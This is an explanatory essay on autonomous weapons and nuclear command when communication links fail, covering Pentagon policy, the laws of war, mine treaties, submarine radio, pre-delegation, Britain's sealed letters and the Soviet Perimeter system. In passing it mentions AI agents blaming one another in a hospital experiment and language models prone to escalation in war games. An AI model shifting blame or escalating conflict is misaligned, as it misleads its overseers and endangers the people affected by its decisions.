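Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review, in which three top officials approve them before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator, and in a blackout it can only break off. The limit on area was added in 2023. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field a weapon without limits on time and area, but the directive sets no maximum, so a week over a whole province would be allowed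 under those limits.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 rules did not allow the legal part of the review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause drops this exception, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon. It is unclear how often the process has been used. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

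### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. President Donald Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so the committees may learn of a change before the public does.

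The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, but it does not mention lost contact. Nobody can meet that definition for a drone in a blackout. If the Pentagon applied it literally, it could not use AI weapons out of contact, unless it counted a drone stopping itself as corrective action. Other parts of the memorandum, such as an instruction to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, support looser rules.

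In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the doctrine's statement that American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". The stated reasons are the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI, not unreliable links. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

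Some in Congress want firmer rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write requirements for reviewing and verifying such weapons into law.

The definitions also leave hard cases open. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm starts out semi-autonomous, because an operator may select a particular formation as a target. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. A narrow reading seems better, even though it lets the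 enemy escape by dispersing. The operator assessed the formation's surroundings, and that assessment does not cover a tank now parked beside a school.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its main task would be to build up large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons, so it would probably affect the number of weapons the United States has more than the rules for using them. The president can create the command himself, but some of its planned budget powers may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In November the House and Senate defence bills still differed over a similar command,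 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### A strike six hours after contact ended

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever a country's own policy. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains the main rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts its basic principles as binding custom.

Suppose that at noon a commander approves a drone attack on a missile launcher parked at an empty farm. He expects to lose contact with the drone within minutes, and it may take until six in the evening to find a way past the air defences.

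The rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. If a launcher leaves and a drone bombs the spot where it stood, the drone may hit a civilian tractor instead. The drone therefore needs a way to confirm that the launcher is still there.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law judges the commander by what he could reasonably expect at noon, not by hindsight. But he knows the strike may come at six, so he has to consider who might be at the farm by then.

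Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that a family moves in, and that any family that does so stays. The chance that civilians are there is about 11% after six hours and 38% after a day. The law sets no numerical limit, but a commander who would accept a 5% chance should set the drone's authority to strike to expire after about two and a half hours. He could allow longer for a more important target, or for one in open desert.

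The commander must also take all feasible *precautions* to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. He has to take the blackout into account when he chooses among his options at noon. The lack of a link at six is a poor excuse for not checking the farm if he could have used a faster weapon, waited for better communications or programmed the drone to look again before striking.

The hardest rule to apply is the duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Suppose that after the weapon is released, a scout reports that the targeted launcher has gone and that families are sheltering in a barn at the site. The commander now knows he should cancel the attack, but he has no way to call the weapon back.

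The commander arguably breaks no rule, because the law does not require the impossible, but he made recall impossible himself by launching a weapon he knew he could not call back. Gunners do the same with every shell, and nobody thinks artillery is unlawful for that reason. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, and much less can change in that time than in six hours. The longer a weapon will be out of reach, the more of the checking the commander has to do beforehand or build into the machine.

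A drone can make some of the checks itself. It could abort if the launcher has gone or if it detects people nearby. But software that recognises a launcher may fail to detect children inside a barn, and no camera can show that the two governments signed a truce at four.

The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A drone with no human watching would have to recognise raised hands, or a wounded man crawling away from his rifle. This is one of the strongest reasons to restrict machines that are out of contact to attacking objects.

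### Who is responsible for a wrong strike

A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law and may owe compensation, whether or not a court convicts anyone. It cannot escape this responsibility by blaming an autonomous weapon's software, because its own officers chose to launch the weapon. Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of an *accountability gap*, in which a machine kills civilians and nobody is responsible, but this is wrong as a general claim because the state remains responsible.

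However, holding a state responsible may not achieve much. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. It punished none of the crew. People made that mistake while they could communicate with their superiors, so the difficulty predates autonomous weapons.

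The gap is more real in criminal law, where a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person had a guilty state of mind. How wide it is depends on why the strike went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who could be responsible |
|---|---|
| The commander sent the drone to hunt in a town, knowing that it often mistook buses for troop carriers | The commander, and superiors who knew and did not stop him |
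| The manufacturer hid bad test results | The manufacturer and its staff, probably under ordinary national law |
| Officials rushed the drone into service without proper tests | The officials, though often only through disciplinary action |
| Everyone took reasonable care, but the software had a fault that nobody could have foreseen | Probably no individual |

Even the first case may be difficult to prosecute, because the International Criminal Court generally requires intent or knowledge, although some war crimes courts have accepted recklessness as enough for a conviction. In the last case nobody deserves punishment, just as nobody would if a carefully tested missile went off course because of a hidden crack in a fin.

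Autonomy makes it easier for everyone involved to blame someone else, as the AI agents did in the hospital experiment. Just Security doubts whether a court could hold the commander responsible if the swarm in its example unlawfully attacked the scattered tanks. A remedy is to name one officer for each launch, who approves the target, the limits and the software version in writing. The record would show what the officer authorised, though a court might still have to decide whether that decision was reasonable.

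### Limits the machine can keep by itself

Governments have faced a version of this problem with mines, and two treaties require some mines to become safe without receiving a message. A convention signed at The Hague in 1907 banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. A 1996 agreement on land mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a failure rate of no more than 10%. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

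The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed similar limits for autonomous weapons in 2021. Its proposal would ban weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, with limits on time, area and the number of attacks, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC also wants humans to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time. Taken strictly, this requirement would forbid using them in a blackout, however tight the other limits were.

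Limits on time and area reinforce each other. Suppose a drone passes 50 civilian vehicles an hour and mistakes one in 1,000 for a target. In six hours it would make 0.3 such mistakes on average. Halving both its search time and its search area would cut the average to 0.075, if the traffic is evenly spread.

A limit on the number of strikes matters most when the software has a serious flaw. If a hundred drones all mistake buses for troop carriers, shorter flights will save some of the buses, but a limit of five strikes for the whole fleet will save most of them. The commander would have to divide the five strikes among the drones before launch, just as missile quotas are divided among separated ships.

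| Limit | How a drone can check it without a link | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Its own clock | The enemy hides until time runs out |
| Area | Its position on a stored map | An enemy fakes the navigation signals |
| Type of target | Its cameras and other sensors | Decoys, or civilian vehicles that look similar |
| Number of strikes | A counter on board | The fleet exceeds its total because each drone has too large a quota |
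| No civilians in view | Its cameras | People are inside a building |

Engineers can make these checks harder to defeat by keeping them separate from the software that chooses targets. A simple device that disarms the warhead when the time is up will work even if the main program has a fault. The drone should also disarm when it cannot reliably determine its position. That safeguard makes it easier for an enemy to stop the drone by interfering with its navigation, so a commander may be tempted to switch it off.

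When a drone explodes on its target, it destroys the log that investigators would want. It could send a short summary to another drone just before impact, if jamming allows. Otherwise investigators have only the launch record and the wreckage.

The Pentagon has trouble monitoring even systems that are in contact. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of ten officials developing AI weapons and tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

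### The UN talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and an expert group was due to report to the existing treaty's review conference in November 2026. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

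A large majority of countries want to go further. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more consultations. Russia voted against and the United States in favour, but a year later both opposed a similar resolution. The resolutions are not binding, and the countries that build the most advanced weapons are among the most reluctant to accept a treaty.

Russia argues that existing law is enough, and India has called a binding treaty premature. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. France and Germany have supported banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans weapons without "meaningful human control" and weapons that target people. In 2023, it counted more than 70 countries in favour of a treaty with bans and restrictions.

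China says it supports a ban but defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a 2018 paper it listed five characteristics, including that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, adding a timer could exempt it. A treaty on those terms would cover few of the weapons that armies want to build.

### Whether unreliable links justify autonomy

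Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a country cannot make its defence depend on a link that the enemy can cut. If every weapon had to stop when it lost contact, the side with the better jammers could disable the other side's weapons. Such a rule might also be worse for civilians, because an army whose drones cannot reach a launcher on a farm may shell the whole farm instead, even if the launcher has since moved.

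Opponents reply that a weapon nobody can stop should not be used, because no list of limits can anticipate everything that might make an attack wrong. The enemy also helps decide when such a weapon is beyond recall, because it can jam communications. If the weapon then hits a neutral ship or breaks a truce, neither government may be able to prevent the next strike.

Unreliable links justify letting a weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has just chosen. They also justify automatic defence against incoming missiles, where a crew may have only seconds to respond and the weapon fires only at objects flying towards it. The argument is much weaker for a drone that searches a populated area for hours, because the blackout that makes its autonomy useful also prevents anyone from sending it a warning that civilians have arrived.

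A strict time limit would partly answer the opponents' objection. If no weapon could attack more than two hours after launch, two governments could agree to stop launching at noon and begin a ceasefire at two. The diplomats at Ghent similarly allowed time for news to reach distant ships.

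## Nuclear forces that may never hear from their government

Time limits on the authority to fire work poorly for nuclear weapons. A country keeps missile submarines at sea so that they can retaliate even if an attack destroys the rest of its forces. If a submarine's authority to fire lapsed whenever it lost contact with its government, an enemy could disarm it by destroying the capital.

Governments want their nuclear weapons always to work when ordered and never to go off without an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the *always/never dilemma*. Another political scientist, Scott Sagan, wrote that governments had asked American commanders "to do the impossible" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Each lock or code that prevents an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one. The dilemma is worst when the weapons are needed for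 retaliation, which is what they exist for, because the enemy's attack may have killed the people who could order a launch. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) points out that command links are also among an enemy's prime targets.

### How a submarine hears its orders

Seawater conducts electricity because it contains salt. A radio wave drives currents in it, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. Engineers measure the effect by the *skin depth*, the distance over which the wave's strength falls to about 37%. For a frequency of *f* cycles per second in typical seawater, it is roughly

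skin depth = 250 / √*f* metres

The wave's power falls to about a seventh over the same distance, so reception gets worse very quickly with depth.

| Signal | Skin depth | Loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| Shortwave, 10 million cycles per second | 8 cm | Tens of billions of times weaker 1 metre down |
| Very low frequency (VLF), 20,000 cycles | 1.8 m | About 80,000 times weaker 10 metres down |
| Extremely low frequency (ELF), 76 cycles | 29 m | About 1,000 times weaker 100 metres down |

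Navies mostly use very low frequency (VLF) radio to reach submerged submarines, which can receive it 10 to 20 metres below the surface. A submarine can go deeper if it trails a long floating wire as an aerial, though the wire limits its speed and turns. A VLF station sends at most a few hundred bits a second, enough for a short text but not for speech. From 1989 to 2004 the US Navy also ran an extremely low frequency (ELF) transmitter in Wisconsin and Michigan. It took about 15 minutes to send three letters, so the Navy could use it for little more than signalling a deep submarine to come up for the full message.

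A submarine cannot reply by VLF, because the waves are about 15 kilometres long and transmitting them takes masts hundreds of metres tall. The captain could raise an aerial and answer by satellite or shortwave, but an enemy might detect the signal or the aerial. So stations on land repeat their messages, and the submarine listens without replying. Headquarters does not expect even one confirmation, which leaves it worse off than either of the two generals across the valley.

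An attack could also destroy the masts, so the US Navy has aircraft that can send VLF messages through a trailing wire about 8 kilometres long.

### Working out why the radio is silent

Shore stations transmit around the clock, even when they have no orders to send. A crew that hears nothing therefore knows that something is wrong but, like the convoy captain, has to guess the cause.

Suppose the chance that an attack has destroyed the government on a given night is one in a million, and the chance that a receiver has failed is one in a thousand. If the receiver goes silent, a fault is a thousand times more likely than an attack. If a second, independent channel with the same failure rate is also silent, the two explanations are equally likely. If a third such channel is silent too, an attack is a thousand times more likely than three separate faults.

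But the channels on one submarine are never fully independent. If a single fault silences all of them on one night in 10,000, the chance that the government is gone stays below 1%, no matter how many channels the crew finds silent.

The news the crew received before the silence matters just as much. In a crisis, the chance of an attack that night might be one in a hundred. A single silent receiver would then be ten times more likely to mean destruction than a fault, and a blown fuse could lead the crew to a disastrous conclusion.

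British Trident submarine captains reportedly check whether *Today*, the BBC's morning radio news programme, is still on the air. Pollock's *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack* takes this story from a 2002 article in the *London Review of Books*. Checking a civilian station makes sense because a fault at a naval transmitter would not silence it. But *Today* does not air on Sundays, so the full test must involve more.

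The crew of the Soviet submarine *B-59* had to make such a judgement on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American warships were dropping small explosive charges around the submarine to make it surface. According to Popular Science's *A few small goofs nearly threw the world into nuclear war*, it had been out of touch with Moscow for days, and its exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The United States had told Moscow that such charges were a signal to surface, but this message apparently never reached the crew. Three officers had to agree to fire, and in the best-known account one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Witnesses later disagreed about how close the crew had come to firing.

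### Codes held at the centre

One way to prevent an unauthorised launch is to lock the weapons and keep the codes elsewhere. In the American system, the president proves his identity with a personal code, and a command post then sends the order. The crew check that the order is genuine by comparing part of it with a sealed code on board, and use another part to unlock the weapons. If no order arrives, the weapons stay locked, so an enemy who destroyed everyone with the codes would prevent any retaliation.

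Military officers have resisted locks on nuclear weapons because a force cut off from its government might not receive the code to launch. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines could launch without a code from shore until the 1990s, and British ones reportedly still can.

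Locks also leave power with whoever holds the codes, who may not be the president. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reported that the Russian and American armed forces each had all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* likewise reports that the Russian General Staff could launch missiles with or without political permission. If more people hold the codes, the system is harder to destroy, but civilians have less control over it.

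### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower chose pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. He started with air defence in the mid-1950s and signed a broader authorisation on 22 May 1957. Officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions, which he approved in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

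Burr (2001) published the instructions themselves, still partly censored. They worked in four steps:

1. Enemy forces launched a major attack, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or an assault on large American forces abroad.
2. The commander could not reach the president, or had no time to.
3. He could then use nuclear weapons in response.
4. His authority lasted only until he could communicate with the president or the president's successor.

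Eisenhower revised the wording himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions. Even so, the text did not clearly distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. Burr concludes that if Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used them first.

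The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* ("JCS" is the Joint Chiefs of Staff) ordered the Atlantic commander to warn crewed forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A recall can turn back bombers but not ballistic missiles.

Eisenhower had said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". But Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a consultant, found that Admiral Harry Felt in Hawaii had passed the authority on to subordinates. Felt lost contact with Washington for part of most days, and his subordinates regularly lost contact with him. The second condition, loss of contact, was therefore often met in peacetime, and only the requirement for an attack prevented the use of nuclear weapons.

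Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept the instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Johnson narrowed them in October 1968. Until then, if the president was dead or missing after an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Blair wrote that some form of pre-delegation lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1998 unnamed sources told the newspaper that parts of it remained. No public document shows what exists today.

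This arrangement was mixed. Silence alone authorised nothing, and even after an attack a commander could decide not to fire.

### Britain's sealed letters

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines. Each letter sits in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News. The captain opens it only if the crew conclude that Britain has suffered a nuclear attack and that no orders are coming. When the prime minister leaves office, the navy destroys the letters unread.

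Outsiders know the possible instructions only from press reports. Forces News lists four: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the American or Australian navy. The version Pollock quotes includes sailing to Australia "if it is still there" but omits an order to hold fire. In July 2026, after Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (tompashby, 2026) reported that the Ministry of Defence had no record of the options. The ministry suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters.

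The letter's contents are secret so that a prime minister can forbid retaliation and still deter an attack. Depending on its letter, a submarine may be fail-safe or fail-deadly, or its captain may have to decide whether to retaliate.

The letter is a very incomplete order. A prime minister writes it in the first days of the job, about a war that may start years later against an enemy nobody has named. Unlike the convoy captain, the submarine's commander cannot expect an explanation later.

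Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that the letters of last resort are far less important than people assume. Prime ministers also choose deputies who can order a launch if the prime minister is dead, so several people would have to die or lose contact before a submarine captain needed the letter.

### What Perimeter does

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, widely known as the Dead Hand. Its main parts are better documented than suggested by its legend as a machine that would destroy the world by itself.

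A government decree of 30 August 1974 started the project, according to Missilery.info. It centred on a rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. After an attack wrecks the ordinary links, the rocket flies over the country and broadcasts the launch order to missiles on the ground. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked a test in which two missiles flew 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first relayed a launch order to the second. The system entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

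That article draws on *Wired* magazine's 2009 interview with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command. In his account, Perimeter normally stays dormant until the leadership switches it on during a crisis. It then uses sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detects any, it checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no more explosions follow for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down. If the links have failed, it gives the people on duty in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

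Sources disagree about how automatic the last step was. Blair wrote in 1993 that only a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders had considered but rejected a fully automatic system, leaving the decision to three duty officers. Yarynich and Hoffman are more convincing, since Yarynich knew the system from the inside. However, officers trained to treat the launch as a routine procedure may not really make a decision, even if the system cannot fire without them.

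Perimeter is fail-safe when it is off. When it is on, it is fail-deadly in Blair's account and mixed in Yarynich's.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader with an uncertain warning of attack could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was true, instead of launching within minutes. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, similarly argued that a delayed response option would be safer for everyone than making a president decide under attack. But Perimeter gives a leader less assurance than its reputation suggests. According to Russian Defense Policy, the retired Russian general Viktor Yesin said that the system still works and that engineers have improved it, but that it could launch only the missiles that survived the first strike.

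| Arrangement | If an attack cuts off the government | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Central codes | Weapons stay locked | Fail-safe |
| US pre-delegation | Senior commanders may fire | Mixed |
| British letters | The captain follows a secret instruction | Mixed |
| Perimeter, switched on | Officers on duty can launch, or the system launches almost by itself | Mixed or fail-deadly |

### Comparing the two risks

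Suppose a navy has 14 missile submarines, as the United States does, and lets each crew fire without a code. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful launch every year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(14 × 50) = 1 − 0.9999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 6.8%

With central codes, the danger is that a genuine order never arrives. Suppose the chance of an attack on the government is 1 in 1,000 each year, and such an attack has a 10% chance of blocking the order. The chance that an order is blocked in this way over 50 years is about 0.5%.

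The two figures measure different things, so they don't by themselves show that central codes are much safer. A wrongful launch could kill millions of people, while a failure to retaliate after an attack kills nobody by itself. The ability to retaliate matters mainly because it may deter the attack.

It is therefore better to compare wrongful launches with the attacks that delegation prevents. Fourteen crews add about 0.14 percentage points to the yearly risk of a wrongful launch. If a wrongful launch is as bad as an attack, delegation is worthwhile only when it lowers the yearly risk of an attack by at least that much. If the risk of an attack were 0.1% a year, even deterring every attack would not be enough. If it were 1% a year, deterring one attack in seven would be enough.

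Nobody knows any of these inputs. Even 3,000 submarine-years without a wrongful launch would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly rate above about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate assumed here. A peacetime record is also weak evidence of how a crew would act after hearing explosions and then losing radio contact. The likelihood of an enemy attack and the deterrent effect of delegation are even harder to estimate.

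The assumption of independence is also doubtful. As with drones that run the same software, one false report could mislead several crews at once, so several launches together are more likely than the calculation implies.

### When an enemy attacks the links

In a conventional war, each side has good reason to attack the other's headquarters, radio stations and satellites. Some of these may also carry nuclear orders, an overlap that scholars call *entanglement*. The country under attack may not know whether the enemy is trying to weaken its conventional forces or preparing a nuclear first strike, so it may use its nuclear weapons while it still can. Atlantic Council (2021) names Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) and later articles by Caitlin Talmadge and James Acton among the most important work on the subject.

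Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that countries risk unintended nuclear use if they let lower-level commanders use the weapons early in a crisis, even if neither side has crossed an established red line. If a local commander with short-range nuclear missiles loses contact just as enemy troops break through, he may fire to save his army, even if his government is about to accept a truce. Afterwards, neither government may be able to stop the next commander. Iran's provincial commands were hard to stop even though a president was alive and state television was still broadcasting.

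The argument for striking the links is that it could save lives if a nuclear attack is imminent. Jones (2019), in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, writes that preventing a country from using its nuclear forces could be the key to avoiding or limiting the damage. If the missiles need a code to unlock, cutting the link keeps them locked. Jones also warns that striking the links could provoke unexpected action by the country's forces, its leaders or its allies.

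The case for leaving the links alone seems stronger. An attacker gains only if the other side's weapons are fail-safe, and governments keep secret whether they are. A government that expects an attack on its links also has a reason to delegate launch authority beforehand, and cutting the links would then not prevent a launch. The exception is when the attacker is sure that a nuclear launch is coming anyway, but false warnings have been common enough to make such certainty suspect.

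Governments can also try to deter attacks on their communication links. In 2018 the United States said it would consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command or warning systems. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) called this a significant and unwelcome change. The threat may discourage an enemy, but it also means that a conventional air raid or a cyberattack could lead directly to nuclear war.

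### Human control and AI in 2026

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep that control (Scharre and Depp, 2026, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is Trump's term for AI).

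Binding rules have made less progress. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Three of the four had already promised human control, so they probably objected more to accepting outside demands than to human control itself.

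The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, 2026).

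For now, AI is mostly entering nuclear command indirectly. Scharre and Depp judge that its use there is "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI, though some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. Early-warning systems already use partly automated tools to detect and track possible missile launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI could improve how they process and check information. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* expresses more concern about "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable missiles before they are fired. If AI makes the missiles and their links easier to find, leaders may be more tempted to attack them early.

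A promise that a human will decide does not cover the information that human gets from machines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) cautions that a leader may depend on AI to interpret a warning or have too little time to question it. This would be especially concerning if the AI were a language model as ready to escalate as those in Payne's war games. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

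The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews of how its weapons might go off by accident or without authorization. For submarines, reviewers would need to examine what a crew accepts as proof that its government no longer exists, and whether one broken aerial or one false report could count as that proof. They would also need to check whether any AI system on board or ashore helps the crew reach that conclusion.
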